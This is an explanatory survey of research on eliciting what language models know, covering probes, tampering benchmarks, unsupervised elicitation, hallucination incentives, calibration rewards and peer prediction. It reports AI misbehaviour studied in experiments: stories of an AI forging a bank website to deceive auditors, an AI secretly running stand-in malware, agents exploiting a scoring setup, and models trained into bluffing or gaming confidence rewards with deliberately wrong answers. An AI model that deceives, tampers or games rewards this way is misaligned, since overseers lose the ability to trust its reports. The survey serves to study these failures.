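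Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the Alice test may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's sentence, rather than representing an opinion. Another experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states her view of the text being classified. The examples show that she always misclassifies texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and classifies other texts correctly. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but remained accurate on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

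Farquhar and colleagues doubt that further consistency conditions could single out the truth, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns had suggested that a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model trained to predict internet text.

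Correct labels remove only some of this ambiguity. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on labelled simple facts scored almost perfectly on such facts from the network's fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the same facts, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they called nearly every true statement false and nearly every false statement true. Probes in the middle layers got both the original and the negated facts right. Testing only sentences without "not" would not have revealed this difference between the layers.

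### Models with a reason to answer wrongly

A stricter test needs a model that represents the right answer but gives a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, the mistake is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so a model should reject 25 + 14 = 49 for Alice and accept it for Bob.

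The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions. For these questions, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so the labels can't determine which one a probe learns to predict. On Bob's questions, probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while some in the later layers gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

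In the hardest test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then faced the hardest quarter of Bob's. The share of the gap recovered is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels and the ceiling from one trained on Alice's. With an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, the best probe reached 0.79, which is about 75% of the way. An alternative method looked for unusual activations instead of the right answer. Without having seen any of Bob's questions, it could tell his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

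CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when it used all the questions, including the hard ones, which is the situation an unsupervised method is meant for. One advantage over the supervised probes was that it rarely followed Bob.

These results are encouraging, but Mallen and colleagues hid the correct answers only from the probe. They trained the model to give correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, so it had to be able to compute them. Computing correct answers might be less useful to a model rewarded only for matching a mistaken evaluator, and a probe might find less information about them in that model.

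Later work has tried richer methods of eliciting hidden knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes decoders that turn activations into words, and proposes training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers recovered it both by ordinary questioning and by analysing the activations, and could confirm the answer because they had chosen the word.

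### Instruments that the AI can fool

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the story of the diamond into short computer programs. The vault is a Python list that initially contains an object called "Diamond". A protector and a robber each carry out a few actions on it, then three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but a hard rock remains, and other code makes the vault report a false shine and a false description. All three measurements therefore wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

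The training data contains 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements correctly indicate a diamond, and in another 10% all three are wrong. The methods get every measurement but no information about which untrusted ones are wrong. They have to score the real diamonds higher than the fake ones.

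One method uses failed attempts at tampering. If the measurements show a diamond's shine but not its hardness, something unusual has probably happened. Researchers train a probe to recognise such cases from the network's activations, then apply it to cases where all three measurements agree. This can work only if failed and successful tampering produce similar activations.

On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, though none matched a model trained on the hidden answers. Another dataset consists of stories in which an AI has to make a profit and may instead plan to deceive the auditors, for example by forging the bank's website. Training on the hidden answers gave almost perfect results here too, so the information was available, but no other method came close. Some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than chance, because what they had learned from those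 stories led them to rank successful deceptions above real profits.

No method closed much of the gap on the most realistic dataset, which was about whether programs are correct. But even training on the true answers worked poorly there, so these failures may be due more to the difficulty of the task than to the methods.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers often hope that training on questions people can check will improve answers to questions they can't, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, estimated statistically from models' results. The benefit of training shrank as the gap between the training and test levels grew. This held across several model families and sizes, and also when models trained on hard questions and were tested on easy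 ones.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models tested on harder problems than those they trained on, for example five-step planning problems after training on three-step ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the harder problems, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO did best. However, when the test presented procedures in a different form from the training, the benefit was almost zero or negative until the researchers designed a two-stage training programme for this purpose. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that training on checkable questions will improve answers to uncheckable ones, because the two kinds may differ in more than the number of steps.

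A related approach trains a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker model, the teacher. The teacher's labels contain mistakes, as a person's labels for a very capable AI would, and the aim is for the student to outperform the teacher. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving methods for this and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full ability. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days and reached 97%, for about $18,000. Both models were small and open, with about 0.5 billion parameters in the teacher and 4 billion in the student.

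This is by far the best result of its kind, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents had access to an evaluation server. The student never trained on the true answers, but the agents could choose among methods according to how well the student did, which real overseers could not do. The Decoder also reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic found that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated, and described the work as practical for problems whose outcomes can be graded.

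### Labels that a model makes for itself

Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct answers, not even for easy questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a version for large datasets, which starts with the model's own guesses and repairs any contradictions. It then divides the questions into groups and relabels each group using the model trained on the labels of the other groups, repeating this process for several rounds.

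On tests of common misconceptions, school mathematics and the helpfulness of answers, the method did about as well as training on human labels. Anthropic also used it to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude Haiku 3.5, and that assistant did better than a similar one trained with human supervision. These are the strongest results in favour of unsupervised methods. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared the method with simpler alternatives. One of these, which repeatedly puts a model's own labels into its prompt as examples, often produced labels of similar accuracy with much less computation.

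*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that several of these methods search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers to which the pretrained model gives the highest joint probability. The pretrained model thus has the role that the prior had in the case of the dead king. Such a method will find true answers that support one another if the model gives them a high probability, but it will find an error instead if the error is just as coherent and the model gives it a higher probability.

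### Three stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests had been too easy. The datasets in those tests had no feature more prominent than truth, contained about as many true statements as false ones, and asked only questions with definite answers. Questions that nobody can check may lack all three properties, so the researchers removed each in turn.

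They used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, neither of them trained as an assistant. The models had to judge statements without writing out any reasoning. The main methods were:

| Method | Correct answers used | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | none | compares the model's probabilities for a positive and a negative answer |
| Bootstrapped prompt | none | puts the model's own labels into the prompt as examples, then repeats |
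| CCS probe | none | looks for consistent and confident probabilities |
| PCA probe | none | takes the direction in which the paired activations differ most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | easy statements | learns from statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Mixed probe | easy statements | adds the CCS loss on the hard questions to the easy training |
| Ensemble | none or easy statements | combines 128 or 256 probes, weighted by agreement with one another or by success on the easy statements |

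For comparison, the researchers also used random probes, prompts with random labels, and ceilings that had access to the correct answers.

**Features more prominent than truth.** The models chose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers then added a feature to one of the two solutions at random, so that it carried no information about which was correct:

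| Added feature | Accuracy compared with the unchanged problems |
|---|---|
| A professor gives the same answer | more than 10 percentage points lower for most methods |
| Unusual punctuation | within 5 points for most methods |
| Past or future tense | within 2 points for most methods |

The professor's opinion probably did the most damage because it was the most prominent of the three features to the model.

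Features that occur naturally in a dataset can have the same effect. In a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, a statement's accuracy was unrelated to whether it was left-wing. With a prompt about political leaning, every method tracked political leaning. With a prompt about accuracy, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. In a collection of online comments, the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every method except the bootstrapped prompt tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

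The PCA ensembles therefore worked on the political statements but failed on the comments, while the bootstrapped prompt did the reverse. Someone without the correct answers would not know which method to use. Canavan and colleagues also tried a remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately to reduce the influence of prominent features. It made no appreciable difference to the problems with a professor.

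**Unbalanced data.** Rule-breaking by an AI is hopefully rare, so a set of unlabelled examples might contain almost none. This should be a serious problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is false, every text ending in "Yes" is false and every text ending in "No" is true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word.

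The results on mathematics only partly fit this argument. CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than when the training data was balanced, but they did as well or better when all the solutions were wrong.

The other test used sequences of ten computer commands. Some came from an AI doing its assigned task, and others from an AI that secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them had an AUROC above 0.75. Performance was poor even with balanced data, partly because of features such as the length of the answer, which Canavan and colleagues describe as distracting.

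The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use the unlabelled sequences, so the imbalance could not affect it. With the larger model it reached an AUROC of 0.87, even though it was trained only on comparisons between numbers. With the smaller model it reached only 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS achieved on balanced data.

**Questions without a definite answer.** Finally, the researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method gives very high or very low scores to the mathematical claims and intermediate ones to the political claims. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variance of the scores came from differences among the mathematical ones:

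relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(all scores),

where the two kinds of claim have equal weight. The figure is 100% if every political claim gets the average mathematical score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two sets have the same average, a figure below 60% means that the political scores are more than four-fifths as spread out as the mathematical ones.

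The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to distinguish mathematics from politics. The bootstrapped prompt classified all politically liberal answers as correct. It gave confident answers to questions that have no agreed answer, and nothing in its procedure would have warned the user.

Ensembles and mixed methods sometimes helped, but none was reliable across the three tests. The study left out weak-to-strong methods and methods that retrain the whole model, and its mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, and newer models that can reason before answering might do better. Still, the study shows that success on the usual datasets is not enough to trust a method elsewhere.

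### What is true and what sounds true

The discussion so far has covered what methods extract from finished models. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed models through pre-training, the stage in which they learn to predict text. They studied OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models whose developers have released many intermediate versions (checkpoints).

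In one test, the prompt contains obviously true and obviously false claims with correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" with the label "false". The model then judges surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and common misconceptions. The rules "label what is true" and "label what sounds true" both fit all the examples in the prompt, but they give opposite answers to the test claims.

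Models switched suddenly between the rules from one checkpoint to another, in both directions, and further training did not steadily move them towards the truth. In a similar test, the answers to the example sums happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the next sum breaks the pattern. The larger OLMo3 model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 81% of these after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The model probably kept its ability to do arithmetic throughout, and the prompt triggered a different rule at the middle checkpoint, since it seems unlikely that the model forgot arithmetic and relearned it so quickly.

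Accuracy on ten common benchmarks stayed stable throughout training, as did the loss on the training text, so neither revealed the switching. A single further training step hardly changed the answers, which is evidence against random jitter. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not stop it. Wen and colleagues suspect that the network has too little capacity for both general methods and shallow shortcuts, and that the text in each stretch of training affects which one it uses. Larger models used the general method more often but still switched on harder tasks.

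The differences can survive later training. The researchers compared two OLMo3 checkpoints, and the earlier one had done better on their tests despite having seen less text. After both received the same training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. One could therefore use such tests to choose a checkpoint. But checkpoints that did well on one dataset often did badly on another, so a test on surprising facts about planets would be weak evidence about other kinds of claims.

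### Only questions with known answers

Mallen and colleagues explain that they left out questions that human experts cannot answer because they would have had no way to tell whether a method was making progress. The same limit applies to every experiment of this kind. Researchers can withhold the true answers from training, but someone must know them to check the results.

A failure is still informative. If a method can't separate truth from a professor's opinion in school mathematics, there is no basis for claiming that it can do so in general, and the direction of its errors shows what it tracked instead. In these experiments, that was often an opinion in the prompt, a political leaning or how plausible an answer sounded, and no one could have predicted this from the theorems.

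Success is harder to interpret, because the correct answers came from people or from other models. PolitiFact's fact-checkers decided which political statements were accurate, so a probe for "what PolitiFact would conclude" would get a perfect score on those statements, just as a probe for the truth would. The same is true of any system that predicts what careful investigators would find. In the stories about deceived auditors, the "true" answer was the one the language model GPT-4 gave about the company's bank account.

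Researchers can make the tests harder by widening the gap between those who supervise and those who grade. Mallen and colleagues describe an approach called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model grade the result. If a method keeps working as the supervisors get weaker, that is some reason to expect it to work beyond the experts' knowledge. But the tests never cover the step from questions that experts can answer to questions that nobody can, and the studies of difficulty found that transfer tends to weaken as the gap in difficulty grows.

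The experiments also use known answers in less obvious ways. Canavan and colleagues used them to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", and they chose which layer to examine by how well CCS did on the unmodified mathematics problems. A real user would have to make these choices on other questions and hope that they carry over. Canavan and colleagues warn that if such a user relied on an unsupervised method to detect an AI that breaks the law in ways people would not notice, the method might fail without anyone noticing until the failure caused a catastrophe.

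## Experiments with right-or-wrong grades

In the experiments above, researchers kept the true answers out of training. Developers more often train models on questions with known answers, and a program gives each response 1 point if it is right and 0 otherwise. The expected grade for an answer is the probability that it is right, so a model does best by giving its most probable answer. For example, one model might give a 99% probability that a meeting took place on a Tuesday, while another gives Tuesday 20% and every other day about 13%. Both do best by answering "Tuesday", so their answers don't show how different their probabilities are.

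### Which features of a belief a score can draw out

A property is any feature of a set of probabilities, such as the average or the most probable value. The theory of property elicitation is about which properties are elicitable. A property is elicitable if, under some score, reporting its true value has a better expected result than any other report.

Suppose an AI has to say when a parcel will arrive. It gives day 1 a probability of 0.4, days 2 and 3 a probability of 0.15 each, and day 10 a probability of 0.3. Its best report depends on the score:

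| Score | Property elicited | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for the exact day, otherwise 0 | most probable value | 1 |
| Penalty equal to the error | median | 2 |
| Penalty equal to the squared error | mean | 4.15 |

An AI graded on whether it names the exact day answers "day 1" and doesn't tell the customer about the 30% chance of a ten-day wait.

There are some properties that no score can elicit on their own. One is the variance, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Someone certain of day 1 and someone certain of day 3 both have a variance of 0. If a score makes 0 the best report for both of them, it also makes 0 the best report for a person who thinks the two days equally likely, because that person's expected score for any report is the average of theirs. But that person's variance is 1. An evaluator can still get the variance by asking for the mean of the day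 number and the mean of its square, and calculating the variance from them.

Confidence in one's best answer raises the same difficulty. Someone who gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4 is 60% confident in their best answer, and so is someone with the reverse probabilities. A person halfway between them is only 50% confident. By the same argument, no score can elicit this number unless the evaluator also asks for the answer, so that the score can depend on whether that answer was right.

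### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading is to blame for much of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. *Nature* published the argument in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Kalai and colleagues start with pre-training. A model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but strangers' birthdays follow no pattern. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact the text never mentions. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They prove that a model could avoid such errors at this stage only by being miscalibrated, which the pre-training loss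 discourages.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but right-or-wrong grading discourages it. Abstaining earns 0, while a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 700 out of 1,000 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one abstains on the remaining 300 and the other guesses, the guessing model averages 730 points to the other's 700 and ranks higher, though it makes about 270 false statements.

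Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The 2025 text prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The 10% guess now earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average. The model that abstains still scores 700, while the one that guesses expects 700 + 30 − 810 = −80.

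This grade elicits the most probable answer and whether its probability exceeds t. Several exams have used penalties of this kind, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold to be explicit because no single model can do best under every possible penalty when the penalty is unstated, unless it is always right.

### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

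In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could still score below a made-up answer.

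*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same grading in four other widely used benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. On a four-option question, even a random guess earns 0.25 points on average. When the model has to write its own answer, guessing raises its expected score only if it has some idea of what the answer might be.

These surveys cover the most prominent benchmarks, and others can differ. Some tests in HELM, a collection of hundreds of evaluations, accept "I don't know", and it is the right answer to many questions in one test of social bias.

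### Objections to the account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination comes from the architecture of language models, not from their incentives. On this view, a model continues text according to statistical patterns and cannot detect when it lacks grounds for a claim. Rewarding "I don't know" would only teach the model another pattern, and it would still have no way to determine when the phrase is appropriate.

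Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of known answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. That proves only that a very simple system can abstain. The objection can also be tested on language models. If their abstentions were unrelated to whether they would have answered correctly, abstaining more often would not make their remaining answers more accurate.

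A more practical objection is that leaderboards may not influence models enough for the account to hold. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that new grading rules affect training directly only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

Deciding when a model should abstain is also hard. An earlier method classed a question as unanswerable for a model unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, searched the training text of the open model Pythia and found answers to 94.7% of the questions this method classed as unanswerable. The exact figure is uncertain because another language model judged whether each document contained the answer, and it agreed with human annotators only 82.8% of the time. Training a model to abstain on a list of such questions could teach it to withhold answers it has some chance of getting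 right. Kalai and colleagues' thresholds avoid this problem because they require no such list. The model is graded only on what it answers, and it has to weigh its own chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme still treats all errors as equally bad and counts a biography with one false date the same as one with twenty.

### One model for many thresholds

Early attempts to train models on stated thresholds failed. One method put a random threshold in each training prompt, but the model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained separate models for different penalties and argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle them all.

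He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in the training algorithm. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version then divides each answer's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight answers, six right and two wrong:

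| Threshold | Penalty | Right answer, before division | Wrong answer, before division | Right answer, after division | Wrong answer, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0.9 | 9 | +2.5 | −7.5 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The division removes the effect of the larger penalty. The threshold can still affect the result when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training, so they dropped the division. Because very large penalties then made training unstable, they gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which leaves the best decision unchanged.

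They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. When they raised the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is good evidence that a language model can determine when to abstain, whatever the mechanism inside it.

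### When training teaches a model to bluff

Sometimes a program can check one answer but not its opposite. For example, a failed test proves that software has a bug, but passing tests doesn't prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) studies what a model learns when developers reward both kinds of answer.

In their main example, the model must judge a Python function. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. It earns r if a checker confirms the counterexample and nothing otherwise. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An attempt at a counterexample earns pr on average, where p is the chance that it works. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predict that honest answers survive training if

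pr/b > 1.

For example, with r = 1 and p = 0.735, the ratio is 1.23 if b is 0.6 and 0.92 if b is 0.8.

The same formula covers abstention. Adding the size of the penalty for a wrong answer to every payoff gives "I don't know" a sure reward, and the condition becomes Kalai and colleagues' rule that the model should answer if p is above the threshold. The failure here is a model that says "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

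The researchers tested the prediction on program checking, school mathematics with an "I don't know" option, and logic puzzles in which the model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In the puzzles, they deliberately gave a reward of b for the claim that the conclusion follows, even without a valid proof. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families and had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each run used GRPO without the division that He and colleagues removed. A run "survived" if the model gave the honest response on at least 60% of the relevant new cases at the end, and "collapsed" if it did so on 20% or less.

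| Task | p before training | Nearest ratio where every run collapsed | Nearest ratio where every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after preparatory training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after preparatory training | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
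| Programs, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. However, many of the figures come from a single run, and the gap for the program-checking models is wide.

Some runs survived slightly below 1 because p changes during training. When only valid counterexamples earn a reward, the model gets better at finding them. If p rises far enough before bluffs displace the attempts, honest answers recover. The paper's title refers to this race. To test the explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs survived and two ended in between.

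The simple ratio also leaves out the correct programs. "Correct" is the right answer for them, and training the model to say so makes it likelier to say the same of buggy ones. The fuller condition is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where p̃ is the success rate weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the strength of the pull from the correct programs. This pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on the right answer for them. On the programming task, 1 + κ started at about 2. Runs with a ratio of 1.25 accordingly fell almost to zero honest answers before they began to climb back.

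A very large reward for finding bugs causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two program-checking models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74% before training. Starting with a large reward and reducing it once p had risen worked better. On the puzzles with three-level proofs, models prepared this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where the unprepared model fell to between 4% and 15%.

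In these figures, "honest" means only that the model gave the right verdict on the cases where bluffing was rewarded. To find out whether the collapsed models still represented the truth, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the activations of the model for two-level puzzles before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of that model. The information was still there, since the probe usually ranked true conclusions above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But with its original cutoff, the probe classed 55% to 98% of the conclusions that did not follow as following, agreeing with the models' false answers.

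### Rewarding stated confidence

A developer can ask a model for a confidence c with each answer and reward both the answer and the confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. One natural choice is the Brier score with its sign reversed, which gives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The model can then get the highest possible reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

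Adding 1 point for a right answer removes this incentive, since it gives the same balance as the safe version of the quiz. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this general approach reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The rewards become

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

If the Brier part of the reward counts double, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

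The balanced reward can also be built from Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. Stating a confidence c, such as 0.6, amounts to answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the rewards across all thresholds add up to 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Using the whole range of thresholds makes it possible to measure the model's confidence itself, rather than only whether it is above a single threshold.

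Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion parameters, on trivia questions from which they had removed some of the supporting documents. Its accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
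| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Double weight did the most damage on hard questions, where the model's chance of being right was most likely to be below one half. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But on one collection of mathematics problems, the double weight did no visible harm, so a bad incentive doesn't always change behaviour within a given amount of training. Models rewarded only for right answers were overconfident. On the same mathematics collection, the balanced reward produced a well-calibrated model with nearly the same accuracy.

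Tan and colleagues tested their models on questions from the same collections as the training questions. Evidence suggests that calibration carries over only partly to other kinds of questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy before and after supervised training on stated confidence. The gap fell from 34 to 14 percentage points on questions like those in training, and from 47 to 25 on others. But on those other questions, the model's confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61). Adding reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence gave the best overall results.

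The model from He et al. had a similar weakness. Seven of the eight benchmarks used to test it came from collections that were not in its training data. When told to answer only if it was at least 90% sure, it got about 19% of its answers wrong, nearly twice the 10% that the threshold allows.

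## Scoring answers by comparison with other answers

Grading in those experiments required a program or an answer key to identify right answers. When neither is available, a developer can still compare an answer with other answers. Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict what somebody else will say. Debate rewards an answer that a judge still accepts after hearing an opponent criticise it. Both rely on separate participants, unlike the search for consistency within one model.

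### Predicting a colleague's answer

Suppose 90% of a dealer's stones are real and the rest are glass. Alice and Bob each test the same stone with an instrument that is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, and nobody will ever learn what the stone is. The simplest scheme pays them $1 each if their reports match. But most stones are real, so when Alice's instrument shows "glass", there is only a 38% chance that Bob's does too, and she is more likely to be paid if she reports "real".

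Peer prediction pays Alice for how much her report improves a forecast of Bob's. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, a third party called the expert gives a probability for Bob's report before and after seeing hers. Alice's score is

ln P(Bob's report | Alice's report) − ln P(Bob's report).

At first the expert gives Bob a 26% chance of reporting "glass". This rises to 38% if Alice reports "glass" and falls to 22% if she reports "real". Her possible scores are:

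| Alice reports | Bob reports "glass" | Bob reports "real" |
|---|---|---|
| "glass" | +0.39 | −0.18 |
| "real" | −0.18 | +0.06 |

Agreement on the rarer answer scores higher. If Alice's instrument shows "glass", she now expects about +0.04 for saying so and −0.04 for saying "real". Her report amounts to choosing one of two forecasts about Bob, 38% or 22%. Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, her expected score is highest when the forecast matches her own probability, and an honest report chooses that forecast.

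This works only if Alice and the expert start from the same probabilities, which economists call a common prior. Suppose Alice believes that 97% of the stones are real. After her instrument shows "glass", she thinks Bob has only a 27% chance of getting "glass" too. Reporting "glass" has the higher expected score only if that chance is above about 30%, so she reports "real" despite her result.

### Agreeing on something other than the truth

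Alice's average score over many stones equals the mutual information between her reports and Bob's, which measures how much each set of reports reveals about the other. The stone matters only because it links the two test results. If Alice and Bob both always say "real", their reports reveal nothing about each other and both score zero. If both swap "real" and "glass" throughout, and the expert knows it, they score the same as honest reporters. The simple scheme that rewards matching reports is worse, because two people who always say "real" match every time, while honest reports match only 68% of the time.

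Qiu and colleagues extend a result by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu to prove that, with a common prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. Their proof covers only strategies in which each participant's report depends only on their own honest answer. Alice and Bob might say "real" whenever the stone's catalogue number is even. An expert who had learned this custom from earlier reports could predict Bob's report perfectly from Alice's. If half the numbers are even, Alice and Bob would each score ln 2, or 0.69, per stone, about fifty times the honest average. A high score is therefore evidence of truth only if the participants can't coordinate more easily on something else.

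### The truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec published a scheme called the Bayesian truth serum, which needs no expert. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will give each answer. The answer earns

ln (actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is geometric, and the prediction earns a separate logarithmic score. Answers that are more common than people predicted therefore earn points.

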